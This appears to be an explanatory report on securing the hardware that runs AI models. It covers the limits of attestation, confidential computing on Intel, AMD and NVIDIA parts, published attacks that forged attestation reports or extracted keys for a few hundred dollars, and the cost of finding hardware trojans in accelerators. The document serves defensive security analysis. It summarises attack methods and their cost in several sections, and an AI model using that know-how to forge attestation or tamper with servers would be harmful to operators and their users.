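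Measured boot also leaves a gap between time of check and time of use, because flipped bits or an attack on running software don't change the recorded hashes. Requesting a new report every hour may not help, since the new signature may cover a measurement from last month's restart. Unmitigated Risk recommends a fresh report for each important operation that includes a hash of the result. This makes it harder to substitute another program, but the genuine program could still have been corrupted after it started.

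Even a truthful report may come from a different machine than the one that receives the user's data. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines these reports with the encryption websites use. They tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

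### Protected virtual machines

Attestation is most useful when the hardware also protects the program after it starts. A trusted execution environment provides this protection. It is a processor mode that isolates and encrypts a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read or change it. Intel's SGX, the oldest one widely used on servers, protects single programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server.

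Cloud companies run virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that divides the server's memory and processor time among customers. An ordinary hypervisor can read everything its customers do. With SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each customer's memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have, and keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory so that the hypervisor can't alter those pages. In TDX, a small piece of trusted firmware does a similar job. The hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine runs, so it can stop the machine at any time.

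This removes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the other customers from the trusted computing base, which still includes the processor's maker, its firmware and the cryptography.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

Nearly all of a language model's computation runs on the GPU, so protecting the CPU is not enough. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU's hardware blocks the host from reading its memory or changing its settings. Hopper does not encrypt the data in the GPU's memory, but that memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, which makes it harder to tap than memory on a plug-in module.

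The link between CPU and GPU runs across the server board, where the host could read or alter the traffic. Before sending any data, the driver in the protected virtual machine has to check the GPU's report and agree on a secret key with the GPU. Both sides then encrypt what they send and attach a code that reveals any change. If the driver didn't check the report, it might set up an encrypted link to a fake GPU.

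Outsiders have had trouble confirming that all this works. The system is proprietary and very complex, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct it from the outside. They examined its security circuits and startup process, tested whether data stayed protected on different routes between CPU and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Customers can switch the mode on without changing their programs, so they may rely on the system without understanding it.

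Encrypting the link costs time, while calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. If transfers normally take a fraction *f* of the running time and encryption makes them *k* times slower, the job takes

1 + *f* × (*k* − 1)

times as long. If encryption makes transfers four times slower, a job that spends 2% of its time on them slows down by 6%, and one that spends 30% slows down by 90%. Measurements on Hopper fit this pattern. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Operators pay more when they keep moving data between CPU and GPU, for instance because a model's cached values don't fit in the GPU's memory.

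Large models need several GPUs, and the links between them also need protection. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that on Hopper, one customer had to take all the connected GPUs so that nobody else shared the links between them. On the B300, in the next generation, Blackwell, an operator can divide the GPUs into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight that share the same switches. The operator's software still controls those switches. A customer can check the processor's report, the GPUs' confidential mode and the state of the links visible from inside the virtual machine, but has to accept that the host manages the rest. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would extend confidential computing to a whole rack of processors and GPUs.

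### Cheap physical attacks

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers broke the protection on Intel and AMD servers four times by attaching a small device to the server's memory. They attacked real processors each time, so their results are firmer evidence than a simulation would be.

| Attack | Disclosed | Products | Cost of equipment | What the team obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
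| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Reading and changing memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, forged Intel reports, and signing keys from a program on AMD |
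| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 | Another customer's protected memory on TDX, and forged TDX reports |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff or a government agency might have. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap needed only second-hand electronics. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker with the stolen key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection.

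The attack that did the most damage to attestation was *TEE.fail*, in which Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines whose official status was fully trusted and up to date. Earlier work had estimated that the necessary equipment cost about $170,000. According to a forum review, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of the forged attestation reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

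TEE.fail defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's GPU without breaking the GPU itself. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, backed it with forged Intel reports, and ran AI workloads without protection. The GPU's signature was valid and its key was still secret, but the evidence that the GPU belonged to the server presenting the report came from the Intel processor, whose reports the researchers could forge.

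Because a stolen Intel key can sign reports for any computer, an auditor who accepts every genuine chip depends on the physical security of all of them. Suppose there are 100,000 such chips and each has a one in 100,000 chance of losing its key to an attacker. The chance that at least one key is loose is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

If the auditor accepts only 500 listed chips, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists and say some operators are introducing them.

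*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reduced the physical access an attacker needs to one brief visit. The rest of the attack runs in software, but the attacker must control the server's operating system or hypervisor. A cloud company has both kinds of access by default. A dishonest technician who can log in to the servers might also have both, as might someone who tampers with a server during delivery and hacks it later. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, as earlier attacks had only read data from it. The most serious result for an auditor is that a virtual machine with a backdoor could obtain a valid report containing a trusted machine's measurement.

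### Outside the threat model

The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) said, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption does not protect against attacks with such devices, and that it would not enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws. It repeated this position in an October 2025 announcement after TEE.fail. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

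The weakness comes from a trade-off Intel made when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers. On personal computers, the encryption varied with every write to memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that on servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, and the processor cannot check that it is reading back the latest version. Intel gave up the stronger method to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Keeping an 8-byte version number for every 64 bytes of a terabyte would take 128 gigabytes. That would not fit on the chip, so the processor would have to store the version numbers in the same exposed memory and check them too.

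Newer server processors have not solved the problem. Intel recommended cryptographic integrity, a stronger setting on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting would stop DDRop only from tampering with other customers' machines, and that attackers could still forge the measurement of their own machines. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, so customers will have to wait for new hardware. Soldering the memory to the board would make tampering harder, but as a reader commented on Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a remote user has no reasonable way to confirm that a server has soldered memory.

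AMD does sell protection against physical attack for other uses. In November 2026 it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips are for edge devices, equipment outside data centres that buyers expect strangers to handle. The announcement does not cover the server processors that host AI accelerators.

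### Attacks by software alone

Three attacks on AMD processors in 2026 needed no physical access, so the vendors' reply does not cover them. The attacks used a malicious hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is designed to stop.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD designed those keys to let a machine prove it was running updated firmware. Once an attacker has the secret, that proof can't be trusted for the affected chip, and a later firmware update is unlikely to restore trust in it.

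XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that a malicious hypervisor could read and modify the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, or forge valid attestation reports. An earlier attack by the team, *SKYFALL*, broke SEV-SNP through the same part of the processor. It let privileged software recover data from inside protected virtual machines, which compromised their secrecy more than their integrity.

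Companies can often fix flaws in firmware, and an auditor can then require reports from the fixed version. But the auditor is still exposed from the day someone finds a flaw until every server has the fix, and can't know about unpublished flaws.

### Who can rely on it?

Defenders of attestation point out that few attackers can get physical access to a server. Flashbots, a company whose service was among those the TEE.fail team attacked, replied that the demonstration used a test system in a laboratory, and that its rules for the live service are meant to keep operators away from the hardware. *TEE Anchor* argues that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack, and proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it guards. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would tie an attestation report to a known data centre. Most attackers who might realistically tamper with an AI service work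 through a network, and a protected virtual machine is a real obstacle to them.

Critics answer that the sellers promise more than this. Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), written for Ars Technica, describes exaggerated promises and misconceptions among companies that use the technology. NVIDIA's design document lists the cloud provider among the parties that a customer need not trust, yet the provider owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any server. The introduction to SEV-SNP acknowledges that it is odd for a customer to distrust a company as operator of the hypervisor but trust the same company with the hardware. Unmitigated Risk concludes that cloud products can support narrow claims, such as which program signed a certificate, but cannot defeat a determined operator. Its author does not reject the technology entirely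 and is building a certificate service on Amazon's version of it.

The critics are right that attestation doesn't protect a system from whoever operates its hardware, and proving a server's location doesn't change that. A location check rules out a hobbyist with a server at home, but not the company that runs the data centre. Attestation is still worth using against remote attackers, as long as nobody presents it as protection from the operator.

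The value of a report therefore depends on who reads it. It is useful to an AI developer that owns its data centres and wants to know whether intruders have altered its firmware, because the developer controls physical access, has no reason to deceive itself, and can keep a list of its own chips. Unmitigated Risk likewise finds that attestation works best when its users own the hardware. An outside auditor who doubts the developer can rely on the report much less, because the developer holds the machines and may be able to forge the evidence with under $1,000 of equipment. Neither the developer nor the auditor can use the report to rule out a trojan that was in the chip when it arrived.

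SAGE, Slalom and AFTUNE share this weakness, because each relies on a trusted execution environment in a processor the operator holds. When the operator is the suspect, the auditor needs to check a proof or repeat the calculation on a computer the operator has never touched.

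## Can a chip be inspected for hidden changes?

A chip's reports about its firmware can't reveal a trojan in its circuits, so someone has to examine the circuits directly. Before manufacture, the circuit exists only as files, which engineers can search repeatedly. Once made, the chip has billions of parts, and the most detailed ways of examining it destroy it.

### Checking the design

Engineers first describe a chip in a language similar to a programming language. Software turns this description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. It then turns the netlist into a layout, which specifies the position and shape of everything the factory will make. Someone could add a trojan at any of these stages.

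The usual way to check a design is simulation. Engineers run the circuit in software with chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. This exposes a trojan only if one of the inputs sets it off. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three bytes, or 24 bits. With random inputs, the chance of producing it in any one clock cycle is

2^−24 ≈ 6 in 100 million

A random simulation would need about 50 million cycles for a 95% chance of setting off the trojan, which is feasible for a small block. If the trigger were 16 bytes long, the chance of setting it off in each cycle would fall to 2^−128, and random simulation would practically never find it.

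Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of test cases, so it covers every possible input. Engineers state a property, such as that a secret key never influences a certain output, and software tries to prove it or find a counterexample. A trojan that breaks none of the stated properties will pass. The proofs also become harder as circuits grow, because a circuit with *n* bits of storage can be in as many as 2^*n* states. The method suits arithmetic circuits fairly well because a multiplier's correct behavior is easy to state, but listing everything a memory controller must never do is much harder.

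Engineers write most of these properties and tests by hand, and researchers are now using language models to speed up the work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on part of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design. The system identified what needed protecting, proposed a threat and wrote tests for a conventional simulator. The part under test, which receives requests and forwards them to other units, accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 of them to working units without checking whether the sender had permission. This is a missing safeguard, not a trojan, and it is harmful only if untrusted software can reach that part of a finished chip. Because language models can invent flaws, Hasan and colleagues want simulation or formal proof to confirm the models' suggestions.

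VeriChat, an assistant from the University of Florida, found a backdoor that its own developers had planted in a small block of encryption hardware, according to the Russian news report *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ. Новый ИИ-инструмент выявляет их за считанные секунды* (Antipov, 2026). The backdoor had a three-byte trigger. VeriChat identified unnecessary storage elements, reproduced the leak of the secret key and proved that the circuit could reveal it. In a separate test, 87.73% of its answers were accurate. The demonstration shows that a language model can apply the right tools to a suspicious block, but not how often it would find a trojan that somebody else had hidden in a large design.

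### Detectors trained on known trojans

Other tools search the netlist for gates and wires that look out of place. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses a neural network to classify each wire as part of a trojan or not, based on the gates around it. In tests on 16 circuits, the detector flagged an average of 98.5% of the trojans' wires and passed 98.1% of the others.

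False alarms are a bigger problem than missing a few of a trojan's wires, because an inspector needs to find only one wire to become suspicious. SALTY did better on the larger test circuits, where it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the clean wires and often less than 0.05%. But even a rate of 0.02% would produce 200,000 false alarms in a design with a billion wires.

The reported accuracy may also not hold for unfamiliar trojans. Mahfuz and colleagues criticise several earlier detectors whose developers trained and tested them on versions of the same circuit. SALTY's developers kept related circuits out of its training data, which is a fairer test. TrojanSAINT, an earlier detector trained with the same exclusion, found 82% of trojan wires on average but only 35% in its worst case.

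However, all of SALTY's test circuits came from Trust-Hub, a public collection that researchers have used for years. The trojans in Trust-Hub may resemble one another even when the circuits around them differ. The results therefore give little idea of how SALTY would perform against an attacker who had studied it, or on a design as large as a modern accelerator.

All of these methods need the design files, which a company that buys accelerators rarely sees. They also can't detect changes made during manufacturing, because a factory can receive a clean layout and still make a different chip.

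### Comparing the chip with its design

An inspector can check what the factory made by photographing the chip with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, December 2022), the best public test of this method, examined four chips from successive generations of manufacturing. Engineers name these generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean smaller parts.

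Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which a red team made ten small changes to the design files for each chip, because the chips themselves had already been made. A blue team then tried to find where each chip differed from its files, without knowing what to look for. Some changes affected filler, the unused space between working parts. Others replaced one logic cell, a small group of transistors that performs a basic operation, with another.

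The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They took thousands of pictures, stitched them together and aligned them with the layout. Software then compared each cell with a picture of another cell of the same type.

| Generation | Cells | Area examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
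| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three they missed were all swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms, and a single speck could hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. They expected better microscopes and software to improve the results.

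Later work showed that they were right about the software. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures, combining 50 examples of each type of cell into a cleaner reference. They detected all the planted changes and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they found that some cells with different functions look the same from the back, most often in the 28 nm generation. Designers of critical chips can avoid those cells with little effect on size or speed.

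The comparison finds differences between the chip and the file. If a trojan was already in the layout, the chip will match it perfectly.

### Power and timing

An inspector can also look for a trojan without opening the chip. Extra gates draw a little power even when idle, and a gate attached to an existing wire slightly delays the signals on it. The inspector runs the same set of inputs on the suspect chip and a trusted reference chip, and compares their power use or timing.

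Two chips of the same design never behave identically, because manufacturing varies slightly. Averaging 100 measurements makes random error about ten times smaller, but doesn't reduce the real differences between chips. A trojan whose effect is smaller than those differences is hard to find. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives the typical detection limit as a trojan 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. In an accelerator with 100 billion transistors, that would be 10 million to 100 million transistors.

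By this measure, the trojan that Amgain and colleagues added to a small language-model accelerator might just be detectable, since it increased power by an estimated 0.07%. The same circuit would use a far smaller share of a data-centre GPU's power.

The method also needs a reference chip that is known to be clean. Becker (2013) asked in a conference talk where to get one. An inspector could measure a few chips from the batch and then destroy them to check that they were clean. The inspector could also sort the chips into groups by their measurements, without a reference chip. But Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2023) point out in *Trojan awakener* that this works only if at least one chip in the set is clean. If the factory altered them all, they will all look normal.

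### Looking through the silicon

Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets infrared through, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits from the back without damaging them. Huang (2023), who built the inspectable device Betrusted, described how to do this with a lightly modified digital camera. The method partly addresses Huang's earlier complaint that nobody could verify the chip they were about to use.

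The light has a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres, which limits the detail to roughly a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre). According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, an automated version can photograph a whole chip in minutes. On a 130 nm chip, it has a reasonable chance of counting the individual gates. On a 22 nm chip, it can only rule out hidden extra logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The images show little of the wiring in the upper layers.

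Huang therefore wants to combine the pictures with the electrical self-test that factories use to find defects. An altered chip could fake the self-test, as it could any software check, but it would need extra gates, and the pictures limit how many it can have. If the self-test is demanding enough, the gates needed to fake its results will take up too much space to hide.

This would work best for small security chips made with older technology, the kind Huang has in mind. For the most advanced chips, Huang expects the tests to be demanding enough only if faking them takes hundreds of gates. Manufacturers would also have to publish their self-tests, which they normally keep secret.

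Lasers can reveal finer detail. Krachenfels and colleagues stopped a chip's clock, varied its supply voltage slightly, and scanned the back with an infrared laser. The reflected light depends on whether each transistor is on or off, so the scan records the circuit's state and can reveal a trojan that hasn't been triggered. They tested this on configurable chips (FPGAs) from the 28 nm and 20 nm generations, and could detect a change to a single logic gate by comparing each scan with one from a clean configuration. An FPGA's owner can make that clean reference by loading a trusted configuration, but an accelerator's circuit is fixed at the factory, so its owner can't make one this way.

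### Changes that leave the layout intact

Two studies suggest that a trojan doesn't have to look like extra or misplaced circuitry. Factories add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, a process called doping. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that someone could sabotage a circuit by changing only the doping, so that the wiring still looks legitimate.

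Within a year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that an electron microscope could reveal the doping in a test chip once its upper layers were removed. The microscope's beam charges the surface, and each contact's brightness depends on how easily the silicon beneath it can replace the lost electrons, so changing the doping changes the brightness. Distinguishing all the types of doping required four times the magnification in each direction, and so up to 16 times as many pictures. The chip was made with a 180 nm process, so its parts were much larger than those in an AI accelerator.

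The second study, *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), presents a trojan built from an analogue circuit as small as a single gate. Verification tools treat every signal as a one or a zero, but this circuit depends on the voltages in between. Hicks told *Communications of the ACM* that no tools for detecting such an attack existed at the time.

In *LAT-UP*, Parvin, Goli and colleagues have since used simulation to show that laser scanning should reveal both kinds of trojan. An inspector would need only the trusted design for comparison, and the scan would not destroy the chip. But the team expected a weak signal from one of the subtler changes and thought it might be hard to detect on a real chip. The scan would also need a special lens that touches the silicon, which lets the laser resolve details of about 200 nanometres, compared with 730 to 870 nanometres without it.

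The changes described in both studies could therefore still be found, but a thorough inspection takes more work because the inspector has to check the doping and consider analogue behaviour as well as count and compare cells.

### Inspecting an AI accelerator

The chips in the 2022 study were tiny. For a rough idea of what it would take to inspect an AI accelerator, suppose that it has two computing dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package) of 800 square millimetres each. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, photographing one layer of both would take

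1,600 ÷ 0.962 × 36 ≈ 60,000 hours

or nearly seven years on one microscope. At the same rate of error, the software would raise about 600,000 false alarms. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each one, they would take almost 1,700 hours.

This probably understates the work. Current accelerators are made with newer processes than 28 nm, so the pictures have to be sharper. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels, and checking the wiring requires photographing many more layers.

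However, the time depends heavily on the equipment and its settings. For a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres, the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from under a minute to almost 31 days. Ruhr University Bochum notes that some electron microscopes are made specially for photographing chips, and a laboratory could also divide the work among several microscopes. A sufficiently determined government could therefore inspect an accelerator this way, but an ordinary auditor could not.

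If the accelerator has eight memory stacks of 12 dies each, an inspector would have to separate and photograph another 96 dies. Memory consists mostly of identical cells, so irregularities are easier to spot than in a processor. The inspector can remove the cooling equipment and examine the backs of the computing dies with infrared cameras and lasers, but in a memory stack the outer dies block the view of those inside.

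X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional pictures of a chip without destroying it, but only slowly and at a few large physics laboratories. According to Huang's post, imaging 20 cubic microns takes about three hours. At that rate, one square millimetre of circuitry 10 microns deep would take about 170 years.

An outside inspector also needs the chip's layout, which is among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Without it, the inspector can only compare accelerators with one another. That may reveal that a few differ, but it can't reveal a trojan they all share.

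### How many chips to destroy

Taking a chip apart to inspect it destroys it, so this method can only cover a sample. The fewer chips the attacker altered, the larger the sample has to be, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a factory may put a trojan into only part of a batch.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large batch contains a trojan, and that an inspector picks *n* chips at random and never overlooks it. The chance that all *n* are clean is

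(1 − *f*)^*n*

For 95% confidence of finding at least one altered chip, this has to be no more than 0.05, which means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

When *f* is 1%, the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the inspector has to examine 299 chips. That number falls to 29 if the attacker altered 10% of the batch and rises to 2,995 if they altered 0.1%.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 299 accelerators would cost about $9 million. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, photographing them would take one microscope about 2,000 years. A small batch needs a slightly smaller sample, because each clean chip the inspector removes raises the share of altered chips among the rest. In a batch of 1,000 with ten altered chips, the inspector needs to sample 258, which is still about a quarter of the purchase.

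These figures assume a perfect inspection. If the inspector has only a 50% chance of noticing the trojan in an altered chip, the sample for *f* = 1% rises from 299 to 598. This assumes that misses are random, such as when a speck of dust hides the trojan. If the method can't show that kind of change at all, a larger sample won't help. The inspector also has to choose which chips to test, since a dishonest seller could send only clean ones.

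Sampling is a reasonable defence against someone who wants to compromise a large share of a data centre's accelerators, but it is almost useless against someone who needs only one. If a single chip in a batch of 10,000 contains a trojan, the inspector would have to destroy 9,500 chips for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker could also alter or swap a chip after the inspector takes the sample, so custody after delivery is important.

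A buyer who expects to be singled out therefore has to examine the chips that will go into service. The available methods are infrared imaging, laser scanning, and measurements of power and timing. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated that any of them can find a small trojan in a current AI accelerator.

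## What must hardware assurance cover in practice?

Even a perfect inspection of every accelerator would leave most of a server unchecked. The server also contains memory from other companies, a circuit board, a management controller, network cards and disks, and technicians open it for repairs. Hardware assurance means finding good reasons to trust all of these, from the first design file to the destruction of the parts. The table lists the stages at which an adversary could interfere.

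| Part or stage | What someone could alter | What a software audit would see | Check that applies | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and licensed blocks | Circuits in the design files | Nothing, unless a test happens to set off the trojan | Formal verification by the chip company, or repeating work on another designer's chip | Trojans that break no stated property, and blocks that both chips share |
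| Fabrication | Circuits or doping in some or all chips | Usually nothing | Imaging a sample and comparing it with the layout | A few altered chips in a large batch |
| Packaging and memory | Memory dies and the links between dies | Flipped bits in stored weights | Error correction and repeated hashing | Malicious logic that returns the right data only to the test |
| Boards | Added, swapped or rewired parts | A list of the devices that identify themselves | Photographs and X-rays compared with a reference board | Swapped parts that look identical |
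| Management controllers | Firmware, settings and accounts | Usually nothing, because the model never uses them | Signed updates, a separate network and independent firmware review | Unknown flaws in genuine firmware |
| Accelerator firmware | Startup code and settings | A version number that the firmware itself reports | Attestation against reviewed versions | Flaws in genuine firmware, and changes after startup |
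| Network and storage devices | Firmware, and any data passing through | Altered files, if a sound machine hashes them | Encryption that reveals any change | Delayed or missing data |
| Physical custody | Anything an intruder can reach | At most a gap in the logs | Guards, cameras, seals and tamper-evident enclosures | Insiders with permission to be there |
| Repair | Replacement parts and reloaded firmware | A new serial number | Repeating the arrival checks before the machine returns to service | Whatever the arrival checks miss |
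| Disposal | Nothing in the running system, but keys and weights may leave the building | Nothing | Wiping, cancelling certificates and destroying parts | Copies that someone made earlier |

### Chips, memory and boards

A chip company rarely designs a whole chip itself. It licenses ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies, and an adversary inside one of those companies could reach every customer's chips. Suppose an accelerator contains 50 licensed blocks and each has a 99.9% chance of being clean. The chance that all of them are clean is

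0.999^50 ≈ 95%

The chip company can verify the blocks if its licences include readable design files. A company that buys the finished accelerator has to rely on proofs or on repeating some of the work elsewhere.

Few buyers can check fabrication, because imaging even one current accelerator would take years of microscope time. But a buyer can make itself harder to target by picking chips at random. If a buyer takes 100 of a distributor's 10,000 chips this way, an attacker who alters one chip has a 1% chance of reaching that buyer. For a 95% chance, the attacker would have to alter about 300, and each altered chip is another opportunity for someone to discover the trojan.

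Memory has a much simpler function than a processor because it only has to return what the processor stored, so operators can test it continuously with error correction and hashing. These methods work well against accidents and flipped bits, but less well against a memory chip that someone has deliberately altered.

Boards are the easiest part to inspect because their components are large. Many electronics factories already use X-rays to check solder joints. An operator could photograph and X-ray every board on arrival and have software compare the images with those of a reference board. As with chips, the reference must be free of tampering.

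### Firmware and the devices that hold it

The main public guidance on protecting firmware is NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018). It covers any device in a computer that holds its own code, including network cards, disks and power supplies as well as the main processor. It recommends that each device accept only updates signed by its maker (protection), check its stored code for changes before running it (detection), and replace damaged code with a known good copy (recovery).

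If an intruder plants a malicious program in a management controller, as in the iLOBleed attack, a controller that follows the guidance would find the change the next time it checked its code and restore the original. But following the guidance doesn't remove flaws in the original code, such as those NVIDIA's researchers found in one supplier's controller firmware. An attacker may also try to reinstall an older signed version with a known flaw, so devices need a counter that prevents downgrades.

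All three functions depend on a root of trust, and for years manufacturers kept their root-of-trust designs secret. Two projects have now published their designs. Google and several partners announced OpenTitan in 2019. Its first version is a small, separate chip on the board, which the chip maker Nuvoton began producing in 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. Chip companies build Caliptra into a processor or accelerator as a block, so an intruder with physical access to the server has no exposed wires to tamper with between the root of trust and the chip it measures.

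Outsiders can check open designs for mistakes and deliberate backdoors before manufacture. But a published design doesn't show that a particular chip matches it, as Huang argued about open hardware in general. A Caliptra block is on the same silicon as the rest of the accelerator, so a factory that can sabotage the accelerator can sabotage the block too.

Devices also need to check one another. The usual standard for this is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the industry body DMTF. It lets one component check another, much as an auditor checks a system through remote attestation, and then set up an encrypted link with it. NVIDIA's driver uses SPDM when it connects to a GPU in confidential mode.

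SPDM can expose a counterfeit network card that has no valid key, but it can expose a genuine card from another customer's server only if the operator has recorded which cards belong in which machine. Many simple components, such as the regulators that supply a chip with power, have no key and can't use SPDM.

Someone still has to decide which firmware is acceptable. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, started a programme called SAFE in which approved security firms review a manufacturer's firmware. The firm publishes a short report with the hash of the version it reviewed. An operator can compare that hash with the one in a device's signed report, and a match shows that the device started the reviewed version. The manufacturer pays for the review, and a reviewer with a few weeks can miss flaws, but the review is much better evidence than the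 manufacturer's own assurance.

For network and storage devices, the better approach is to avoid having to trust them. If the sender protects data the way a confidential GPU's link does, a malicious network card can delay or drop the data but can't alter it unnoticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this protection into the accelerator itself. Only the accelerator would decrypt incoming data, and it would encrypt its results before the rest of the server could reach them. This would remove the disks, the network cards and most of the host computer from the trusted computing base.

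### Custody, repair and disposal

Physical access undermines many of the other checks. DDRop showed that one brief visit to a server can be enough, so an operator has to know who has been near each machine. A tamper-evident enclosure shows when someone has opened it. It may be a sealed case whose surface is hard to copy, and a guard compares that surface with an earlier photograph. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors and its own power supply, and erases the secret keys when someone breaks in.

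Tamper evidence is enough for an owner who inspects the machine often and can tolerate discovering an intrusion late, but not if an intruder needs only an hour with the machine. An enclosure also doesn't stop a technician who has permission to open it, which is why secure sites require two people to be present.

Repairs make this harder. A data centre that has 10,000 accelerators and replaces 5% of them each year would make 500 replacements, or about ten a week, and each one gives somebody a reason to open a server and install a new part. If staff inspect machines carefully on arrival but not after repairs, an attacker only has to wait for a breakdown. Refurbished parts are a particular worry because they may already have been in someone else's machine.

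Hardware disposal can affect integrity as well as secrecy. A discarded processor may still hold the key that signs its reports, and the TEE.fail attack showed that an attacker with one stolen key can forge reports about other computers. An operator should therefore remove each discarded chip from its list of accepted devices, even if it also destroys the chip.

### What data centres use in 2026

Signed firmware and Secure Boot are now common in servers. Google has put its own Titan root-of-trust chips in its servers since 2017. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered attestation and a confidential mode since the H100. But these features protect only customers who use them.

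Stronger protection exists mostly in specifications rather than in deployed hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection and code checking in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, so attacks on that environment can undermine the GPU too. Caliptra can't help accelerators designed before it was ready, because it is a hardware block that can't be added to a finished chip. Large cloud companies publish too little about their machines for outsiders to say how many follow SP 800-193 throughout.

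### RAND's security levels

The most widely used scale for AI security comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Its five levels are defined by the attackers a company could withstand, from amateurs at Security Level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at Security Level 5. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers.

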